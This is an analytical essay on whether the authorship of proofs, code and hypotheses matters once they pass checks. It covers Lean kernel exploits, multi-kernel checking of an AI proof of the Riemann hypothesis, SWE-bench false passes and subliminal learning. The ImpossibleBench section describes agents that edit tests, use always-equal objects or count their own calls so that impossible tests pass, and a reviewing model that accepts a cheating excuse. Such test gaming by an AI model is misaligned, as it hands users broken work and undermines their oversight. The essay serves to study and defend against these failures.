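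The Collatz bug was more dangerous than Hulin's because it worked even through *Comparator*, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator runs the submitted code in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks that it proves the statement in a separate file that the user trusts. Hulin's bug did not affect people who used Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that the bug worked only if hostile code was running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways of getting a bad proof accepted.

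People may still notice an exploit that the checkers miss. Max writes that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could find the cheat, and so could Claude. He and his co-author Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, have bet $256 on whether reviewers will still be able to catch such flaws quickly. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it but take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. Either a bug or a misleading formal statement counts as a flaw.

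Thomas expects AI systems to try to fool the checker, but he doubts that their exploits will stay hidden for long, because exploits tend to be brittle. If someone writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source, the front end rejects it at once. Code that interferes with how Lean works also has to use distinctive commands, which reviewers can often find with a simple text search. He worries most about size. A small exploit is easy to find in a small file, but an AI system can produce 100 million lines of code and hide the exploit anywhere in them.

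### Is a second checker worth having?

Lean stores each finished proof as a complete object that other programs can check again. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks this is a heavy burden with little benefit. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case yours breaks down, but that won't start either when you need it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written five days after the Collatz proof appeared, Paulson says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda also missed the error.

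Isabelle and its relatives represent theorems as a protected type of data, which the rest of the program can create only by calling the kernel's rules of inference, so they don't need to keep the proof afterwards. Paulson's deeper complaint is about what goes into the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in one of those rules. Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar logic, has had soundness bugs in its kernel's treatment of recursive functions. Isabelle's main system constructs these data types and functions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson doesn't claim that this makes Isabelle immune, and says that people have found soundness bugs in it too.

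De Moura draws the opposite lesson about independent checkers in the postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post. He argues that checking with a second kernel still works if users keep both up to date, because fooling both programs took a different bug in each. He also reports that nanoda caught all the further bugs that Selsam found.

That last fact weakens Paulson's case but does not quite refute it. Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, so the result shows that nanoda would have stopped proofs that exploited them, not that it has ever stopped a proof someone seriously offered as correct. But Paulson's evidence comes mostly from a period when nearly every proof came from an honest source, so a second checker had very little to catch. It is much more useful against a source that may be searching for flaws.

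How much harder it is to fool several checkers than one depends on how independent they are. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding a usable flaw in any given checker. If the chances were independent, the attacker would beat three checkers at most once in a thousand attempts, and less often if the flaws were hard to combine in one proof. There are two reasons to expect a higher figure. First, checkers may share code or ideas. Mario Carneiro's *lean4lean*, for instance, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for the data types involved was ported from the kernel. Second, an AI that is good enough to find a flaw in one checker is more likely to find one in the next. Breitner suggested that the Lean and nanoda bugs came to light so close together because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

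Stored proofs are also safer to check when the source is untrusted. An exported proof is inert data, so a checker can examine it without running any of the author's code. Without a stored proof, checking the claim again usually means rerunning the author's program, including any harmful code in it.

Paulson seems right about large kernels, and Lean's developers have moved closer to his position. In August Breitner released a tool that builds any of Lean's data types from five very basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for the result. Others are simplifying the official kernel's logic. A simpler logic also makes it easier to write more checkers. By December a public collection of Lean checkers had 36 entries.

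### Checkers that come with a proof

Adding checkers makes an undiscovered bug less likely to matter. A mathematical proof that a checker never accepts a contradiction would rule out a class of bugs at once. In late July Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. He worked on it with Claude for a few weeks but abandoned it because it was too slow. He then turned to a checker that somebody could prove correct once, in advance.

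The result was *con-leche*. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) calls it the first kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. A model interprets each definition as a set, so that every accepted theorem is true. A contradiction can't be true in any model, so con-leche can never accept one, however clever its author. It is also fast enough for ordinary users to run, since it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

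This guarantee still rests on several assumptions, one of which is that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Logicians cannot remove this assumption, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but it is not very worrying. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the theory behind con-leche would be a problem for much more of mathematics than one AI-generated proof.

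The official Lean kernel also had to check the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. This matters more than usual because Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The claim that con-leche is safe is therefore itself an AI-generated claim that has passed a check. Anyone who doubts it can run the proof through nanoda, or read the statement to see whether it matches de Moura's report.

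Finally, the theorem is about con-leche's code, but a computer runs a compiled version of that code, and the compiler or the *runtime* (the supporting software that a compiled program relies on) may have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes an example. While using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of reviewing code, Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in a basic Lean function that extracts part of a text string. They used the bug to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean displayed with its usual blue check marks. Ilunga stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

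To guard against this kind of problem, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. This second checker, *con-ron*, runs on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, so a compiler bug that made con-leche accept a bad proof would probably not affect it. Someone who uses both checkers still has to trust Aeneas and the computer's hardware. Since October 2026, a single Lean command has been able to recheck a project with all the programs in the table.

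| Checker | Who wrote it | What people have proved about it |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers, in C++ | No consistency proof |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey, in Rust | No consistency proof |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, in Lean | A proof was under way in October 2026 |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner, in Lean | It never accepts a contradiction if set theory is consistent |
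| con-ron | An AI translation by Breitner, in Rust | It follows con-leche's algorithm |

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

These tools faced a public test a month later. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2, apart from a family of zeros that mathematicians already understand. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to Dirichlet *L*-functions.

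Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it inappropriate to post something so unreadable. He wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end, and that he had little mastery of one of the main areas the proof uses. No human expert had read the argument and could vouch for it. If Claude had found a way to make the kernel accept an invalid proof, Alpöge might not have known.

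Eight days earlier, on the Xena Project's blog, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The day after the release, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities published answers to all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared full confidence in the proof.

**Does the formal statement match the claim?** This was the easy question, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. For the generalised version, Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the formal statements and explains why they match the intended claims.

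**Does the code compile?** Compiling a project this large takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. He then compiled it on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported successful builds that produced the same exported proof. Their agreement rules out a faulty computer or a false report by one person, but not a flaw in Lean, which they all used.

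A Lean project can change what Lean's own notation means, so a theorem that appears to state the Riemann hypothesis may state something else. To check Alpöge's code, Lean users wrote a separate file that contained only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and a function of con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in that file.

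**Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people, written in different programming languages, all accepted the exported proof. Rubinstein ran his own tests on the 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. In his tests, nanoda also accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the results rely on.

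Claude helped to find the proof and was also involved in checking it. It wrote con-leche, and Rubinstein used a version of Claude to run his tests. This would be a serious concern if only Claude had checked the proof, but Bailey wrote nanoda, and the official kernel is much older than any of these AI systems. Many other people also ran the checks. For an invalid proof to pass, the same exported data would have had to trigger flaws in all these programs, after people had spent the summer looking for such flaws.

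Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a much shorter proof of the same theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it, including all those in the table. It comes from the same company and AI, so it is not independent confirmation. But it answers much of Thomas's worry about size, because it leaves far less room to hide an exploit and far less code for a suspicious reader to search.

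It no longer matters to the truth of the Riemann hypothesis that an AI did much of the work, but the AI's role did affect how much checking was reasonable. One run of one kernel would have been ample if an honest mathematician had written the proof by hand. Because the AI might have been able to find kernel bugs, the proof needed to be checked by several kernels, using an inert export.

### A human proof on the same day

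A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, a second proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis appeared. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) of Stanford posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo and described it as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a number theorist also at Stanford, had studied the draft for months and given extensive feedback, and so far it was looking good. Vakil wrote that he had great faith in Conrad's judgement. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft before announcing it.

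The draft was 940 pages long. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Vakil added an update about eight hours later. Several people had told him of problems in the proof that they had found with the help of different AI models.

Anyone judging the two proofs by origin alone would probably have preferred Masullo's, which had a human author and an expert reader who had spent months on it. The other came from an AI, and even its human co-author had not mastered the mathematics. Within a day or so, checking had given mathematicians strong reasons to accept the AI's proof and new reasons to doubt Masullo's. Mathematicians don't need to rely on the track record of the AI models that found the problems in Masullo's proof either, because they can check the particular steps the models flagged.

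A reported problem may be a gap that Masullo can fill, though, rather than a refutation, and Vakil had said from the start that he hoped readers would fill small gaps. The problems concern only whether Masullo's argument also proves the theorem, which Alpöge's proof establishes.

The pair is also very weak evidence about whether humans or AI systems write better proofs, because the two differed in more than their origin. A kernel had already accepted Alpöge's proof when he released it, whereas Masullo's was an unfinished draft that appeared about a year early. If Alpöge had posted his 250,000 pages without the Lean code, nobody would have known whether to trust them. AI-written papers without a formal proof can fail too, as OpenAI's three withdrawn ones did. Conversely, Hales recalls that people spent about 20 work-years formally proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack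 spheres, long before AI could do such work. These cases fit the idea that the check matters more than the author, but they are a handful of famous examples. A fair comparison would put many human and AI proofs through the same check and count how many of those that passed later turned out to be wrong.

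## Code that passes its tests or its proof

Unlike a faulty proof, which can only mislead its readers, a faulty program can delete its users' files. Computer users had to decide whether to run strangers' code long before AI systems wrote any. One solution is *code signing*, in which the producer attaches a digital signature to the program, and the user's machine confirms cryptographically who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature records only the program's provenance, so it gives users a reason to run the program only if they already trust the signer.

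Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, called such schemes weak because they depend on "personal authority", and even trusted people sometimes make mistakes or act maliciously. Necula's alternative lets a user run a program from anyone, provided that it comes with a proof that it is safe:

1. The user publishes a *safety policy*, which sets out what a program may do (for example, which parts of the memory it may read) and what it must deliver at the end.
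2. The producer writes the program and labels each loop with a statement that holds every time the loop repeats.
3. A simple procedure turns the program and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
4. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
5. The user's machine works out the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof really proves it.

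The proof is quick to check, even though it may be hard to find. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula to be proved changes too, and the proof will usually no longer fit. If it still fits, the altered program is also safe. The user therefore doesn't need to know who wrote or handled the program, but does have to trust the policy and the software that checks the proof.

In one of Necula's examples, a short program adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only permitted memory and, if it finishes, to return a whole number. A program that ignored the list and always returned zero would satisfy this policy, and so would one that ran forever. The policy is meant to protect the machine, so this is not a defect. But a user who wants the right total needs another check, or a reason to trust the programmer.

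### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into instructions for the machine. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could turn harmless source code into a dangerous program.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated its own source code. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The source code of both programs then looked clean, but every new copy of either program was compromised.

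Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of checking source code would help. He was right about source code, but users can check other things. An annotator of Thompson's lecture notes that their PhD dissertation describes a countermeasure. One way to expose the trick is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been rigged and works predictably, the final output should match it bit for bit. The second compiler could hide the trick only if someone had rigged it in the same way.

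Proof-carrying code avoids part of the problem, because the proof is about the machine instructions that will run. The user still has to trust whatever compiled the proof checker, though. Most verified software today involves a similar choice of which translator to trust. For example, Lean (2026) describes SampCert, a library that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. It has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, and Amazon's cloud business uses it. A custom tool extracts the version in use from the Lean code, bypassing Lean's compiler, so users have to trust that tool instead.

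### How often passing patches are wrong

Most programs have tests but no proof. The best evidence on AI-written code that passes its tests comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a description of a problem and a copy of the project's code, then writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to solve the problem. The patch counts as a success if it passes tests taken from the project developers' own solution. Some of these tests check that the patch solves the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. Many developers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software engineers screened for quality.

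*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to find differences between each patch and the developers' fix. About 30 per cent of the patches behaved differently, although a difference is not always an error.

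In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported that points had imaginary coordinates. The AI's patch stopped these false errors by switching off the check in the mode where they occurred. The patch passed its tests, but in that mode the program now also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51, often because the problem description was too vague. They estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches are wrong, counting none of the undecided patches as errors. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the figure would be more than a quarter.

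In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied tougher tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. They used a language model to write tests for code that the patches affected but the original tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch those that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8 per cent. For instance, one task required a program to convert a password to text before using it. The original test supplied a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion had passed.

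Other audits of SWE-bench give lower figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches written by an agent that used GPT-4, in which 12.75 per cent were wrong but had passed the tests. The figures differ partly because some auditors checked more thoroughly than others. Stricter tests can also reject a correct patch because it works differently from the developers' version. Yu and colleagues tried to rewrite tests that did this, but their figure of 19.8 per cent could still be somewhat too high.

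### Does the false-pass rate depend on the author?

These audits report the share of passing patches that are wrong. Calculating the false-pass rate, the share of wrong patches that pass, also requires the number of wrong patches the tests caught. The published scores allow a rough estimate of this rate. The first agent in the table passed 394 of the 500 tasks and failed 106. If all 106 failing patches and 83 of the passing ones were wrong, it produced 189 wrong patches, of which 44 per cent passed.

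| Agent | Audit | Passing patches | Of these, wrong | Estimated false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | Yu and colleagues | 394 | 83 (21%) | 44% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | Yu and colleagues | 384 | 78 (20%) | 40% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | Yu and colleagues | 384 | 65 (17%) | 36% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | Yu and colleagues | 387 | 60 (16%) | 35% |
| CodeStory | Wang and colleagues | 311 | 26 (8%) | 12% |
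| LearnByInteract | Wang and colleagues | 301 | 23 (8%) | 10% |
| OpenHands | Wang and colleagues | 265 | 19 (7%) | 7% |

The bottom three rows count only patches that failed the projects' existing tests, so the two audits are not comparable. Within each audit, the rate varies between agents, though some of the variation could be chance because there are so few patches. The differences are large enough to affect rankings. In *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to add better tests, Amazon's agent led its closest rival by four patches. Seven of Amazon's patches and three of the rival's failed the new tests, which removed the lead.

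The high false-pass rates also mean that much of the confidence in a passing patch comes from the agent's own record. About 62 per cent of all the first agent's attempts were right, compared with about 79 per cent of those that passed. A pass meant much less for patches from earlier program-repair software. *ComPass* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that most of the patches that passed were wrong.

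It is harder to say whether humans and AI systems differ. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Nobody told the maintainers which were which. They accepted 68 per cent of the human patches, but only about a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed. METR treats the 68 per cent as a measure of how inconsistent reviewers are and, after adjusting for it, still estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing AI patches.

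Many of these rejections were about style or a project's standards, so they don't show that the code was wrong. In other cases, the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else. METR warns against treating the study as a contest between humans and AI. The human patches had usually been reviewed and revised, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

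People also write code that passes its tests but is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of small programs in which novice programmers' patches passed the tests they were given but failed others. None of these studies gives a false-pass rate for both AI systems and experienced programmers under the same conditions, so an editor can't use these figures alone to justify holding AI-written code to a stricter standard than a stranger's code.

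### Who wrote the tests, and who had seen the answers

The origin of the tests matters too. Wu and colleagues, who audited 33 studies of patches and the tests used to judge them, recommend recording who wrote each test, when, and whether the agent could see it or its results while working. An agent that writes its own tests may misread the problem in the same way both times, and then its wrong patch will pass. In one older experiment, researchers were repairing the program that runs PHP code, and the patched version helped to judge its own tests.

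Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of them. One set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. Some of the patches counted as failures in the table above may therefore be correct. If so, the actual false-pass rates are higher than the estimates.

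A model can pass an unfair test of this kind if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes, which were public and had evidently been in their training data. On one task, the hidden tests required a particular option, and GPT-5.2 recalled its name from the project's release notes. If a model remembered the fixes, its score may not predict how well it will fix a bug that nobody has fixed before. This matters much less to someone deciding whether to use a patch than to someone judging the model, since a correct fix is just as useful if the model remembered it.

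OpenAI recommended a harder collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 per cent of its tasks were also broken. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1 per cent.

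### Tests that no correct program can pass

Measuring a false-pass rate normally requires someone to decide which passing programs are wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering tests to contradict the written instructions, so that every pass is false. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4 when given 2, a test in the "one-off" version of the task requires 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The researchers discarded any altered SWE-bench task that the original human patch, or a patch that changed nothing, could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version.

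The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit several times. Their instructions were to follow the written description, stop and report any faulty test, and not change the tests. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, which the researchers call cheating.

GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 49 per cent. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in the one-off version. GPT-4.1, an older model, cheated so rarely that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 cases to classify. The false-pass rate of the same tests can therefore vary widely between models.

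Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. For one task, two tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that compared as equal to any text, so both tests passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once made a function count its calls so that it could return a different answer the second time.

The rates also depended heavily on the circumstances:

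- **Instructions.** On a set of shorter, conflicting programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest. For o3, the strictest instructions lowered the rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks. Letting them read the tests without editing them stopped only one of the methods.
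- **A way out.** When agents could hand a faulty task to a human, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Estimating a program's false-pass rate therefore requires knowing more than which model wrote it. GPT-5 can be among the worst or the best sources, depending on its users' instructions and whether it had access to the tests, so a useful record of provenance would include both.

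These rates come from 2025 models and don't carry over to ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass the tests honestly. But the experiment suggests running the original tests on a fresh copy of the project, and keeping some other tests that the agent has never seen, as a precaution. This works better than asking another AI to look for cheating. Claude models that reviewed the agents' work caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the shorter problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case the reviewing model accepted the agent's explanation that it was preserving "backward compatibility".

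### A proved compression library

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input the specification mentions, including those that no tester would think of trying. In spring 2026, ten AI agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, and proved important parts of it correct. One of the main theorems of their library, *lean-zip*, is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

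decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

so compressing a file and then decompressing it always gives back the original. (This theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.)

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know that anyone had proved the code correct, and asked it to look for faults. Claude spent a night *fuzzing* the library, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the code that the agents had proved correct, but it had found two faults outside what the proofs cover.

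One bug was in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, and the agents had proved nothing about that part. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the library used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean up to that point. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* was close to the largest number the machine could represent, the sum exceeded that limit and wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and might write far more data than they could hold. An attacker can sometimes use this kind of error to take control of a program.

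The compression code came from AI agents, but the more serious fault was in software that Lean users had been relying on for years. Distrusting the library because AI wrote it would not have led anyone to that fault. The archive reader, however, had no proof, so a user had the ordinary reasons to ask who wrote it and how carefully they had tested it. kirancodes.me compares the result to a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which fuzzing found no bugs in the verified stages but found some in an unverified one.

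The specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding two errors in the mathematical specification of an encryption method in libcrux, a verified cryptography library, and a third in a proof that the library's documentation described as complete. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. The library's developers had written that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. If the report is right, a program could match that specification and still do the wrong thing. It would then help to know who wrote and reviewed the specification, but not who wrote the program.

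### Traits that pass through a filter

With *subliminal learning*, the property that matters is one that nobody had thought to check. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, while studying what happens when developers train one language model on another's output. The design has four stages, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) and several other follow-up studies repeat with small changes:

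1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. They filter the answers to remove any reference to the trait.
4. They train a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same original model, on what is left, and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

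The student often picks up the teacher's trait, although it has seen only numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments removed between 23 and 38 per cent of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Cloud and colleagues also passed on traits through code and written reasoning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

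In the original number experiments, the effect appeared only if the teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. If the two models started with the same weights, then under certain conditions a step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's also brings its weights closer, whatever the output is about. Shuffling the numbers in each answer destroyed the effect, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes, so a reader could not have spotted the teacher's trait in the numbers.

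Later work has made this condition a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models that differed in their starting weights, training data or design. They counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

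| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin is therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually far weaker without it. In one family of models, Tang and colleagues found that much of the effect remained when they drew numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher used each one. That differs from the earlier shuffling result, and researchers have not settled what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links the effect to a common shortcut in which developers train only a small set of added weights, but Tang and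 colleagues produced the effect in a small model without that shortcut.

The trait can also outlast several rounds of training. Vo and colleagues trained a model to favour owls, trained a fresh copy of the original on its numbers, used that copy's numbers to train another, and continued for ten generations. The teacher mentioned owls every time it had to choose an animal. The first student did so 55.6 per cent of the time and the tenth 21.1 per cent, whereas the original model never did in 300 answers. (The researchers chose two of their three starting teachers because more of their output survived the filter, so these rates may not be typical.)

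This is a strong case for keeping provenance. Suppose a company has two files of number sequences, one from an unbiased model and one from a biased model that shares its origin with the model the company wants to train. Both files pass a filter that allows only digits and punctuation, but a developer who knew where they came from would use only the first. A stricter content filter wouldn't help, because there is no objectionable content to remove. A fondness for owls is harmless, but Tang and colleagues cite work by Askin and colleagues on misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies, spreading in a similar way.

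A defender of verification can answer that the filter worked. It checked whether the files contained only digits and punctuation, and they did, whoever produced them. But the company was worried about how a model would behave after training on the files, and nobody had verified that. The company could have trained a trial copy of the model on each file and compared the copies' answers, which is how researchers discovered the effect.

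This answer is correct, but the person doing the checking has to know what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can pick up a different trait from the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait can miss it. The result can also depend on the test conditions. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that accompany each conversation, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, though measurements inside the models still showed a shift towards the owl-loving teachers. A developer who doesn't know where the data came from would have to test for every trait in every setting, while one who does know can greatly reduce the risk by choosing data from an unrelated model.

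The record would also have to cover who selected the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant in which the biased model only scores its agreement with existing examples, and researchers keep the highest-scoring ones. Code, like numbers, can carry traits, so a program that passes all its tests, has a valid proof and is safe to run might still be a bad choice for training a model related to the one that wrote it.

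## Hypotheses that survive an experiment

Even a well-run experiment passes some false hypotheses, so the origin of a hypothesis can matter more than the origin of a proof. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses of the form "this drug slows the growth of these cancer cells", and 1 per cent of them are true. A laboratory tests each one once. The test has a *power* of 80 per cent, meaning it detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time. It has a *significance level* of 5 per cent, meaning it gives a positive result 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. If nothing else goes wrong, the significance level is the test's false-pass rate.

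Of the 10 true hypotheses, 8 pass, along with about 50 of the 990 false ones, so a hypothesis that passes has only about a 14 per cent chance of being true. If a second laboratory repeats the test on everything that passed, with new samples and the same standards, about 6.4 true hypotheses and 2.5 false ones pass again. A hypothesis that passes both tests has about a 72 per cent chance of being true.

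Each pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 80/5, or 16, whoever proposed it. The odds here are 1 to 99 at the start, 16 to 99 after the first pass and 256 to 99 after the second. The table gives the resulting probabilities for four generators.

| Share of the generator's hypotheses that are true | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |
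| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% |

### How many hypotheses the laboratory tried

To use the table, a reader needs to know what share of the generator's proposals are true. The number of hypotheses tested doesn't enter the calculation directly. If 1 per cent of the proposals are true, a hypothesis that passes one test has a 14 per cent chance of being true, whether the laboratory tested a hundred hypotheses or a hundred thousand.

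But readers seldom know what share of the hypotheses are true, and the number tested helps them estimate it. On average, the share that pass is 5 per cent plus three-quarters of the share that are true. If 400 out of 1,000 pass, nearly half of the 1,000 are probably true. If 58 pass, the best estimate is about 1 per cent, but it is rough because the number of chance passes typically varies by about seven either way. Even if every hypothesis were false, 58 passes would not be surprising.

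A reader who hears about one success but not the other 999 tests can't make this estimate. They might assume that the idea came from a scientist whose hunches are right 30 per cent of the time, and conclude that it is 87 per cent likely to be true.

This mistake becomes easier to make as proposals take less effort to produce. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2025) that AI systems generate hypotheses much faster than scientists can check them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

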